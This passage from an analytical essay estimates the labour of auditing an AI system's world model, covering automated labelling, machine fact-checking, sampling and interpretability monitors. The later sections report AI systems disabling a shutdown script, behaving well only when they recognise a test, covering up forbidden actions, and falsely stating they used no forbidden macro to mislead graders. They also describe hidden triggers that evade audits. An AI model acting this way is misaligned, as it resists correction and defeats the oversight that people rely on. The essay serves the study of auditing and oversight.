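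If auditors could find the rule inside the model, they could change it temporarily and see whether the answers about otters and seals changed too. But this would show only that the model used the rule in the cases they tested. Redundant storage is a problem even in knowledge bases that people write, such as the cancer thesaurus with its 62 repeated relationships.

### The effect on the reference case

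Suppose general statements cover all 25 million facts in the reference case, with each statement covering ten on average. Suppose also that 2% of the facts are exceptions, which the model lists separately. If *N* is the number of facts, *c* the number covered by each statement and *e* the share of exceptions, the auditor has to read

*N/c + eN*

items. That comes to 2.5 million general statements and 500,000 exceptions, or 3 million items instead of 25 million. At 25 seconds each, they would take about 10 person-years instead of 87.

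But a general statement probably takes longer to check than a specific fact, because the reviewer has to think about where it might fail. At two minutes per general statement, the total would be about 43 person-years. If each one took more than about four minutes, reading the individual facts would be quicker.

The next table allows two minutes for each general statement and 25 seconds for each exception.

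| Facts covered by each general statement | 2% exceptions | 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 person-years | 50 person-years |
| 30 | 16 person-years | 23 person-years |
| 100 | 6 person-years | 13 person-years |

As the general statements cover more facts, the exceptions make up a larger share of the remaining work. With 10% exceptions, the audit would take at least 8.7 person-years, however few general statements there were. The table also assumes that the model lists every exception. If the model leaves out penguins, for example, the reviewer has to think of them without help.

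None of the studies measures how many facts a typical general statement covers. SNOMED CT's specimen concepts average about three to a group, and its 5,812 eye findings, which are grouped more coarsely, average 60 to a group. But concepts in the same group share types of relationships and may not share the same facts, so these figures don't show which row of the table is most realistic.

The 25 million facts may also be partly compressed already, because the figure is based on Cyc, which includes many general rules. If most of them are general statements, the auditor still has to read nearly all of them, so inheritance doesn't reduce the 87 person-years. It only saves the auditor from reading the much larger number of facts that follow from those statements.

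Compression is least useful for finding a rare harmful item. A hidden trigger could be stored as an unlisted exception, and an auditor who read only the general statements and listed exceptions would miss it.

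## How far language models can label and check in place of people

In 2021, Byrnes suggested buying Cyc, which started an exchange about who would write the labels in a human-legible world model. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought Cyc was hardly worth buying because researchers could already get similar knowledge out of language models. Byrnes was happy to have a legible model by any means, but didn't see how software would label it clearly. For instance, a label might have to show that "friend" means a Quaker. Byrnes had assumed that people would write hundreds of thousands of these. At the 3.4 hours per entry that *Webster's Third* took, even 100,000 labels would take 170 person-years.

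Gwern replied that models could generate knowledge graphs too. He added that sampling a model's output can show that the model knows something, but not that it doesn't. This limits what auditors can learn from sampling, because they sometimes need to establish that a model lacks some knowledge.

Gwern was right about the cost, since language models can now describe a concept or write down a fact for a fraction of a cent. How much human work this saves depends on how often the models are wrong and whether anyone can tell when they are.

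### Labelling the units of a learned model

Labelling a learned model starts with choosing the units to label. One option is neurons, the individual numbers that a neural network computes in each layer. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the first network's activity as a combination of a few units from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each of these units will stand for one concept.

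Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled units of this kind in three steps:

1. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of text (words or parts of words) and recorded where each unit was active.
2. They showed a language model 40 short passages that activated a unit, with the activating words marked, and asked it to describe the pattern.
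3. They gave the description to a language model along with other passages, and asked which of them would activate the unit. The more answers it got right, the higher the description's score.

One unit, for example, was active on phrases like "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The language model described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. Two language models wrote descriptions that scored about as well as a person's.

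Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million units, or $10 for 50,000. Scoring them with an open model costs $588 per 100,000 units for one of the two main tests and $676 for the other, which together is about 63 times as much as writing the descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller gap with a commercial model. Describing 540 units cost $5, and scoring the descriptions cost $45, nine times as much. At those prices, describing and scoring 50,000 units would cost about $4,600.

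But a real model can have far more units than a person has concepts. The sparse autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, have about 2.1 million units. Describing and scoring all of them would cost about $194,000 at Andrylie and colleagues' prices, or $27,000 at those of Paulo and colleagues. If people spent five minutes on each unit instead, this would take 87 person-years, which happens to match the estimate for checking all 25 million facts in the reference case.

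Some units are active too rarely to label. In one set of 131,000 units, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens, and another 15% were active no more than 200 times. Using text closer to the units' training data cut the share that were never active to 1%. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger would still worry about that 1%, because ordinary text hardly ever contains such a trigger.

### What the scores leave open

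A description can score well and still be incomplete or misleading. Each test that Paulo and colleagues tried has its own blind spot.

| Test | How it works | What it can miss | Cost per 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A model decides whether a whole passage activates the unit | Which words in the passage matter | $588 |
| Fuzzing | A model decides whether the marked words are the activating ones | Whether the context matters | $676 |
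| Simulation | A model predicts how active the unit is at each word | Passages that don't activate the unit, which researchers usually leave out | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Embedding | Software compares the meaning of the description with that of each passage | Much of what people look for in a description | about $50 |
| Intervention | Researchers change the unit's activity and see whether the model's output fits the description | What activates the unit in the first place | no figure |

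Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing scores matched these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match. Simulation and detection scores correlated at about 0.6, and embedding scores at only 0.32.

The first four tests cover only what activates a unit, but some units are easier to explain by their effects. The text that activated one unit had no simple pattern, but the unit made the model write words related to reputation. An auditor who relied on detection scores might have dismissed it as meaningless.

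The descriptions that Andrylie and colleagues generated had a median score of about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.50. On average, 85% of the examples that matched a description activated the unit. But the descriptions covered only 64% of the examples that activated it, missing about a third. If a unit labeled "polite French" also responded to a trigger phrase, the label could easily leave that phrase out.

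None of these tests shows whether the model's facts are true.

### Better labels

A language model that describes a unit in one pass can misdescribe it, because the language model sees only examples that activate the unit. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents test competing descriptions. For each description, an agent wrote 12 passages that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It ran them all through the model being studied and revised the description where it failed. One unit had been labeled as responding to expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the unit responded mainly to informal French. For another unit, quite different descriptions did about equally well, so the agent flagged the unit as having several meanings.

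A revised description ranked first for 64% to 83% of units, depending on the language model. But each unit had four revisions and one original, so a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good. The French example is better evidence because the test exposed a specific mistake.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) restricts labels to a small formal language. A label can specify an exact word, any form of a word or a category such as colours, and it can combine these or limit them to a context. The labels were about as accurate as plain-language ones but shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. Units that behaved alike also received more consistent labels, which could help software group likely duplicates before a person reads them.

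The highest accuracy so far is for ordinary neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had agents experiment on the neurons of an open language model and write descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. When a model used the descriptions to simulate strong firing word by word, the simulation undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron.

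Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the description gives the wrong answer for 5% of passages, whether or not the neuron fires in them. A reviewer who used it to search the 100 passages would nearly always find the right one, but would also pick about five in which the neuron didn't fire. The simulation result also covers only strong firing. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity increased the model's prediction error by 2.9%, so weak activity matters little on average, but it could still matter in a rare case.

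In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a similar model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2% to 4% are still not understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found that just 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who also worked on the study by Tigges and colleagues, calls the new estimate preliminary and warns that it depends on what counts as one job.

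Interpreting all 50,000 concepts in the reference case from scratch, at 3.4 hours each, would take 84 person-years. If only 2% to 4% of them needed a person to do this, the work would take 1.7 to 3.4 person-years.

### Drawing a knowledge base out of a model

An auditor needs a list of facts to check, which labels alone don't provide. One way to get a list is to ask the model for it. GPTKB is a series of knowledge bases that researchers at TU Dresden and elsewhere built this way. They start with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and ask a language model for facts about him in the form of subject, predicate and object. They repeat this for each new person, place or other named thing that appears in the answers.

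*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) describes the first version of GPTKB. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with a stronger model in *GPTKB v1.5*. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) added a way to distinguish things with the same name in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*.

| Version | Language model | Facts | Entities | Cost | Time |
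|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days |

At v1.5's price per fact, 25 million facts would cost about $3,500. That price is about 1/40,000 of the $5.71 that Paulheim estimated for each statement in Cyc.

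Many of the facts are wrong, however. Hu and colleagues had software check 1,000 random facts from v1.5 against the web. It rated 75.5% as true, 19.5% as false and the rest as plausible. In a manual check of 100 facts, 75% were true and 14% false. At those rates, 25 million facts would include 3.5 to 4.9 million false ones.

Version 2.0 addresses Byrnes's worry about ambiguous labels. If a knowledge base identifies things only by name, the city of Munich and the film *Munich* end up as one entry. In version 2.0, every entity also has an identifier and a short description, and a language model decides whether each new mention matches an existing entity. Hu and colleagues checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. Merges were correct 98% of the time when the names matched and 91% of the time when they differed. All 100 sampled pairs with the same name but separate entries were different things.

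A knowledge base like this contains only what the model outputs when prompted. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) calls it a lower bound on what the model holds, because the wording of the prompt affects the answers. One model produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish but 51,200 in English. So an auditor who finds no nerve-agent recipe in the knowledge base can't conclude that the model lacks one, especially if its developers trained it to refuse such requests.

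An audit of this kind could be manageable, though, for subjects that a model discusses freely. GPTKB Studio lets anyone extract a knowledge base on a chosen topic. A run on Germany took 6.3 days and produced 223,237 facts about 29,423 entities. At the rates Gao and colleagues measured for film facts, one person could check them all in about a year. Razniewski and others have proposed that developers eventually release such a knowledge base with every model so that auditors can inspect it.

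### Machine checking of facts

Language models can also check facts against a source. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether a quoted passage supported each of 1,000 statements that a model had extracted from climate-science papers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.62 to 0.69 with one another, and Gemini scored 0.64 to 0.70 with them. Replacing one of the people with Gemini would have made little difference to how well the reviewers agreed.

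Most of the statements were supported, which makes it hard to tell how good Gemini was at catching unsupported ones. Its verdict matched the majority of people's on 97.7% of the 1,000 statements, with an agreement score of 0.80. From those two figures, Gemini differed from the majority on 23 statements, and roughly 60 statements were unsupported. If half of those 23 were unsupported statements that Gemini accepted, it missed about a fifth of the unsupported statements.

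Also, the test only checked whether a paper supported a statement, so a statement that faithfully reports a wrong paper still passes. The reviewers already had the relevant passage, whereas an auditor often has to look for evidence.

*AutoPKG* (Hongwimol, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to label facts about products in online shops, such as a computer's memory capacity. On a sample of 1,000 items, the model and human annotators gave the same answer 86.7% of the time, with an agreement score of 0.83. The researchers estimate that the model saved about 2,560 hours of annotators' work, or 1.3 person-years.

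A disagreement rate of 13% would be high for an audit of a mostly correct model, because many of the flagged items could be false alarms. Suppose 5% of the 25 million facts in the reference case are wrong. A machine that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct facts would send about 2.4 million of them to people, and checking those would add eight person-years of work and find no errors.

Machine checking is hardest to trust where people disagree. *Selective Reception* (Miller, Baumgarten and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract relations between ideas from the medieval commentaries of the Jewish scholar Nachmanides and his interpreters. Two experts judged 147 of the relations, and their agreement score was only 0.18. On the 60 relations where the experts agreed, Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement score of 0.35 with them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.04, barely better than chance.

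The models seldom invented a connection between ideas, but they often mislabeled the connections. The experts found errors in 44% of the relations labeled "symbolizes", against 12% for the vaguer "associated with". Some of what adults know about other people, such as whether a remark was an insult, may be more like these commentaries than like a computer's memory capacity, in that auditors have no agreed answers to test a machine against.

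### Errors that models share

Asking several models works well for catching one model's mistakes if their mistakes are independent. Suppose the reference case contains 1.25 million wrong facts and each of three models misses 20% of them. If the misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8%, or 10,000. But if half of the wrong facts each model misses are misconceptions that all three share, all three will miss at least 125,000.

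Models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Checking with models from several companies therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were independent.

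Some of this overlap may come from the questions. If one wrong option is tempting, people will tend to choose it too.

Shared errors are most harmful when the checker resembles the model under audit. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often stronger when the judge and the model it judged came from the same company. For example, if a world model and its checker both learned from web pages that goldfish have a three-second memory, the checker would probably mark that statement correct.

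*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher overlap. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A vote among several models can be slightly more accurate than the best single model. Hongwimol and colleagues had five leading models vote on whether to add, merge, rename or discard entries in their product database. The panel's agreement score with human annotators was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for its best member. Voting may work better when all the voters are strong.

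It may be better to use disagreement among the models to decide which questions a person should check. The majority vote of the 15 models was wrong on 15.7% of the legal questions, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. So in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong, at least one model had the right answer, and sending every disputed question to a person would expose most of the vote's errors. But 15 models would probably disagree about a lot of questions, including many that the majority got right.

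### Correcting the machine with a human sample

Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating machine judges against answers that are known to be right. Auditors who want to know a model's error rate can do this with a method called prediction-powered inference. A machine checks all *N* facts, and people check a random sample of *n* of them. Let *f* be the machine's verdict on a fact and *y* the human verdict, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The estimate is

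*error rate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)*

where the first sum covers all the facts and the second covers only the sample. The first term is the share of facts that the machine flags. The second is the average difference between the human and machine verdicts, which corrects for the machine's tendency to flag too few facts or too many.

Suppose the machine flags 5% of the facts in the reference case, and people check 3,000 facts at random. They find 60 wrong facts that the machine passed and 30 correct facts that it flagged. The correction is (60 − 30)/3,000, or one percentage point, which raises the estimated error rate from 5% to 6%.

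The margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

*1.96 × √(Var(f)/N + Var(y − f)/n)*

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies from fact to fact. With 25 million facts, the first part is negligible. The margin in the example is about 0.6 percentage points. Without the machine, people would have to check about 5,700 facts to get the same margin, or 110 hours of work instead of 58 at 70 seconds per fact. The saving depends on how closely the machine's verdicts match the human ones. If they match badly enough, Var(*y* − *f*) is larger than Var(*y*), and the auditors would do better to ignore the machine.

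This method works even if the machine shares misconceptions with the model under audit, because the human verdicts don't depend on the machine. But the sample has to be random and the reviewers have to be right. If they also believe the story about goldfish, the correction won't remove that error.

The method corrects the average, not the individual facts. In the example, 2% of the sampled facts were errors that the machine had passed. That suggests the whole model contains about 500,000 such errors, of which the auditors have found only 60.

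### Reading only what machines flag

Suppose machines check all 25 million facts and flag 5%, and people read only those 1.25 million. At 25 seconds each, the human work falls from 87 person-years to about 4.3. People would need another 0.3 person-years to identify the concepts, since nearly every concept would have at least one flagged fact. The machine checking would cost much less than the human work. GPTKB 2.0 made 47.7 million calls to language models, and at the same average price, 25 million calls would cost about $3,700, not including searches for evidence.

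The number of errors left afterwards is *N* × *e* × *m*, where *e* is the share of facts that are wrong and *m*, the miss rate, is the share of wrong facts that the machines pass. The next table assumes that people correct every wrong fact they read. The middle column is closest to the rough estimate of a fifth for Gemini.

| Share of facts that are wrong | 5% missed | 20% missed | 40% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
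| 1% | 12,500 errors left | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 5% | 62,500 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

If 5% of the facts are wrong and language models miss 20% of those, people will correct a million facts and reread 250,000 that were already right. The error rate will fall from 5% to 1%.

This works only if the model is already mostly right. If 19.5% of the facts were false, as the automated check found for GPTKB v1.5, there would be 4.9 million errors, and reading 1.25 million facts would leave at least 3.6 million errors uncaught. To catch 80% of the errors, people would have to read at least 3.9 million facts, which would take 13.5 person-years.

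Finding the remaining errors by hand would be slow. In the case with 250,000 left, people reading the flagged facts would have found an error every 31 seconds on average. Only about one in 95 of the facts that the machines passed would be wrong, so a reader would find an error every 40 minutes. Running similar machines again might not help much, because many of the remaining errors could be misconceptions that those machines would also pass.

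Checking for truth also won't flag an accurate recipe for a nerve agent. Auditors would have to use the language model to look for dangerous content instead and measure its miss rate separately, which is difficult when there are few known examples to test it on.

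## When a sample is enough and when everything must be read

An auditor who only wants to know a world model's average accuracy can read just a small fraction of it. This takes hours rather than years, and machine checks can reduce the reading further, as in prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a share *p* of the model's facts are correct. Reviewers pick *n* facts at random and score each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The scores have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so their average has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The margin of error is the square root of that variance multiplied by *z*, which is 1.96 for the usual 95% level. Setting the margin equal to *ε*, the largest error the auditor will accept, and solving for *n* gives

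*n = p(1 − p)z²/ε²*

If the model is 90% correct, estimating its accuracy to within five percentage points takes a sample of 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.96² / 0.05², or about 138 facts. At Gao's 70 seconds per fact, checking them takes 2.7 hours. An auditor who has no idea how accurate the model is can assume it is 50% correct, which requires the largest sample, 384 facts, and takes seven and a half hours.

The formula doesn't include the model's size, which is why the work needed barely changed in Gao's tests on larger graphs. Size matters only if the sample is a large part of the whole. For a model with 1,000 facts, a sample of 122 would be enough instead of 138.

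Making the margin of error ten times narrower requires checking a hundred times as many facts. Narrowing it from five points to one takes about 3,460 facts, or 67 hours of review. Narrowing it to a tenth of a point takes about 346,000 facts and 1.5 person-years, even if reviewers group the facts by concept.

Measuring accuracy in more detail also takes more work. A model that is 90% correct overall might be right about nearly all of geography and wrong about a third of medicine. Estimating the accuracy of 1,000 subjects separately, each to within five percentage points, would take about 138,000 facts and at most 1.3 person-years. Doing the same for each of the 50,000 concepts in the reference case would mean reading about 109 of the 500 facts on each, more than a fifth of the model, and would take 19 person-years.

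### Why samples miss rare items

Suppose reviewers check *n* random facts and find nothing harmful. If a share *r* of the model were harmful, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *r* is the share that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *r* is close to −*r* when *r* is small, so the bound is roughly

*r = 3/n*

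If a sample of 138 facts contains no harmful ones, the reference case could still contain more than half a million harmful facts. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 would still leave open the possibility of 25,000.

The table shows how many of the 25 million facts reviewers would have to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful fact. It allows 25 seconds per fact and leaves out the time for identifying concepts, which is at most a third of a person-year.

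| Harmful facts in the model | Facts to read | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30,000 | 0.1 person-years |
| 250 | 298,000 | 1 person-year |
| 25 | 2.8 million | 10 person-years |
| 5 | 11.3 million | 39 person-years |
| 1 | 23.75 million | 82 person-years |

A single harmful fact could be anywhere in the model, so reviewers would have to read 95% of the model to have a 95% chance of finding it. For the same chance of finding all 25 harmful facts in the third row, they would have to read 99.8%.

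These figures assume that reviewers recognise a harmful fact when they see it. If they overlook one in five, reading the whole model once gives an 80% chance of catching a given harmful fact. A second, independent reading would raise that chance to 96% and the total labour to about 174 person-years.

### Reading only what bears on a question

A targeted audit covers only the parts of a model that are relevant to a particular question or behaviour. An auditor worried about chemical weapons, for example, could have reviewers read all the chemistry facts. If chemistry makes up 1% of the reference case, that is 250,000 facts, which would take less than a person-year to read. If the model contains 25 dangerous facts and all of them are filed under chemistry, the reviewers will see every one. A random sample of the same size would have a 22% chance of including any of them.

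An audit can also start from a system's odd behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models, was working through a list of maths problems when it learned that the computer would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

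### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Nanda and colleagues work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Their team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely, but in December 2025 they announced that they had given this up to work on specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

One reason was that ambitious work, both their own and other people's, had made less progress than Nanda and colleagues expected, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act over many steps. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured success by how closely the autoencoders reproduced a network's activity. But nobody could say how close was close enough, or what a slightly smaller error would allow people to do. The field got mixed results when it tried autoencoders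 on practical tasks. The team had predicted that classifiers built on them would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly wrong. Autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

The other reason was that partial understanding had already proved useful. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had to understand that one direction well enough to change it, but didn't have to explain the rest of the network.

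Nanda and colleagues disagree among themselves about how much curiosity-driven research to do, and they don't say that complete explanation is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. But Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking. One critic commented on the post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical uses of their discoveries, and that a field that requires practical results within ten years may never make such discoveries.

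Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

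A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, but most of Lindsey's reasons concern the company's current need to explain particular incidents. Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

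These decisions are only indirect evidence of how much work a full audit would take. Explaining every mechanism in a network means working out how it computes its answers, but an auditor who checks facts needs to know only what the network represents as true. All of that could become readable while much of the network's computation remained unexplained.

Some researchers also think the laboratories have been too pessimistic. Cammarata argues that the field gave up on reading networks directly because of misleading early examples. In InceptionV1, a closely studied image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the design made 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret, with no change in the model's size or training data. In the blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes this work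 but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey's team has had more success with translating a model's activity into ordinary language. Tools of this kind now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

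1. The verbaliser receives the activation (the model's internal numbers) for one token at a chosen layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers.

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that help the reconstructor. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, the score is

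*1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (variance of h)*

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text written by another Claude model, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without making sense to a person, so the two parts could have developed a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

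The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions showed that the model took the user for a Russian speaker well before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers. In another case, during training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. Its written output included no reason for this, but the descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work.

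Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of responses, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. For comparison, they counted 4% of responses in ordinary coding sessions.

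On a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, though, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it. This is partly because a sample can miss rare items. If the relevant passage makes up 1% of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. But descriptions of tokens right next to the openly stated suspicion didn't mention it either, so a larger sample might not have solved the problem.

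The most demanding trial used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden aim: to do whatever it believed the reward model, the program that scores answers during training, would score highly. It had learned about the reward model's preferences from documents describing a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 of them, such as including chocolate in recipes. AI agents then had to find the root cause of its behaviour. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could do this without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't help.

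Even in this case, the method had limits. The autoencoder started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained some information about the study. When the researchers applied the method to a later layer, the descriptions included some of the preferences but not reward models. Agents with the tool also didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviours themselves. And when agents could search only the early training data, which included the fictional study, they found the answer so quickly that the autoencoder gave no benefit.

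The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, for example, a description might name a book the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text, but has no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

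Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, a transcript of that length would produce about 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Language models can search and summarise the descriptions, but then the auditor relies on a second model to interpret the first. The method also covers only what is active while the model processes a particular text, so a fact that no test text activates would never appear in a description.

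### What a targeted audit cannot find

Targeting saves work only if the auditor knows where to look. The chemistry audit would miss a recipe filed under gardening, or a trigger phrase unrelated to chemistry. The post by testingthewaters quotes a 2021 observation that people were still discovering capabilities, including harmful ones, in large models years after training. Nobody could have targeted an audit at those capabilities in advance.

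Most of the successful investigations began with a clue. Somebody had noticed the answers in Russian before anyone looked for a cause, and the agents examining Haiku 3.5 were told in their instructions that the model was misaligned. So the results are better evidence that the method can explain a known problem than that it can find an unknown one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that their method needs no specific question. An auditor who asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian may get a plausible guess, but their method produced descriptions that mentioned Russian without any such question. This widens the search, but the auditor still has to choose which conversations, layers and tokens to examine, and will miss a trigger that is absent from those conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it, even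 when other methods can detect it.

Tests of an auditing method have a similar weakness, because researchers can test it only on problems they have thought of. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It could do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of their approach, argues that judging research by such tests will favour methods that score well over those that produce understanding. It also says that natural language autoencoders may invent the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description.

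A sensible compromise is to read the most worrying subjects in full and sample the rest. In the reference case, reading all the chemistry facts and a random 300,000 of the others would take about 1.9 person-years at 25 seconds per fact. If the sample contained no harmful facts, the estimated rate of harmful facts outside chemistry would be at most about one in 100,000, which could still mean nearly 250 of them.

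### How fast people can take in information

Auditors must read everything to be sure of covering the places nobody thought of. The speed of human thought puts one rough limit on how fast they can do this. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits a second in tasks from typing to playing video games. A fast typist, for instance, produces about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the surrounding characters make it fairly predictable.

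Landauer estimated that a lifetime's memory holds a billion bits, which would take about 14 person-years to read at 10 bits a second. Byrnes expects an advanced system's world model to reach terabytes, and reading one terabyte at the same rate would take about 110,000 person-years.

The comparison is weak in several ways. Zheng and Meister's figure comes mostly from how fast people act, and people may take in text faster. By the same measure, someone who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 20 bits a second, which would halve both totals. The size of a file is also a poor measure of how much information it contains. A neural network may store its numbers with far more precision than it needs, or hold the same fact in several places.

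An auditor doesn't have to absorb every bit. If 5% of the facts are wrong, a verdict of right or wrong carries only about 0.29 bits on average, so the verdicts on all 25 million facts come to about 7 million bits, which a person could express in 200 hours at 10 bits a second. But the auditor also has to work out each verdict, which includes looking things up. A billion bits spread over 25 million facts is 40 bits per fact. Reading that would take four seconds, but Gao's reviewers needed about 25 seconds to validate a fact. For a model the size of a person's, finding evidence therefore takes longer than reading. For a terabyte of distinct information, reading alone would be infeasible.

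### Keeping an audit up to date

If the model keeps learning, as Byrnes expects, part of the audit will be out of date before it is finished. For a model that stays the same size, the work of updating the audit each year is roughly the work of a full reading multiplied by the share of facts that change that year. In the reference case, a full reading takes 87 person-years, so the yearly update takes about 0.9 person-years if 1% of the facts change and 8.7 if 10% do.

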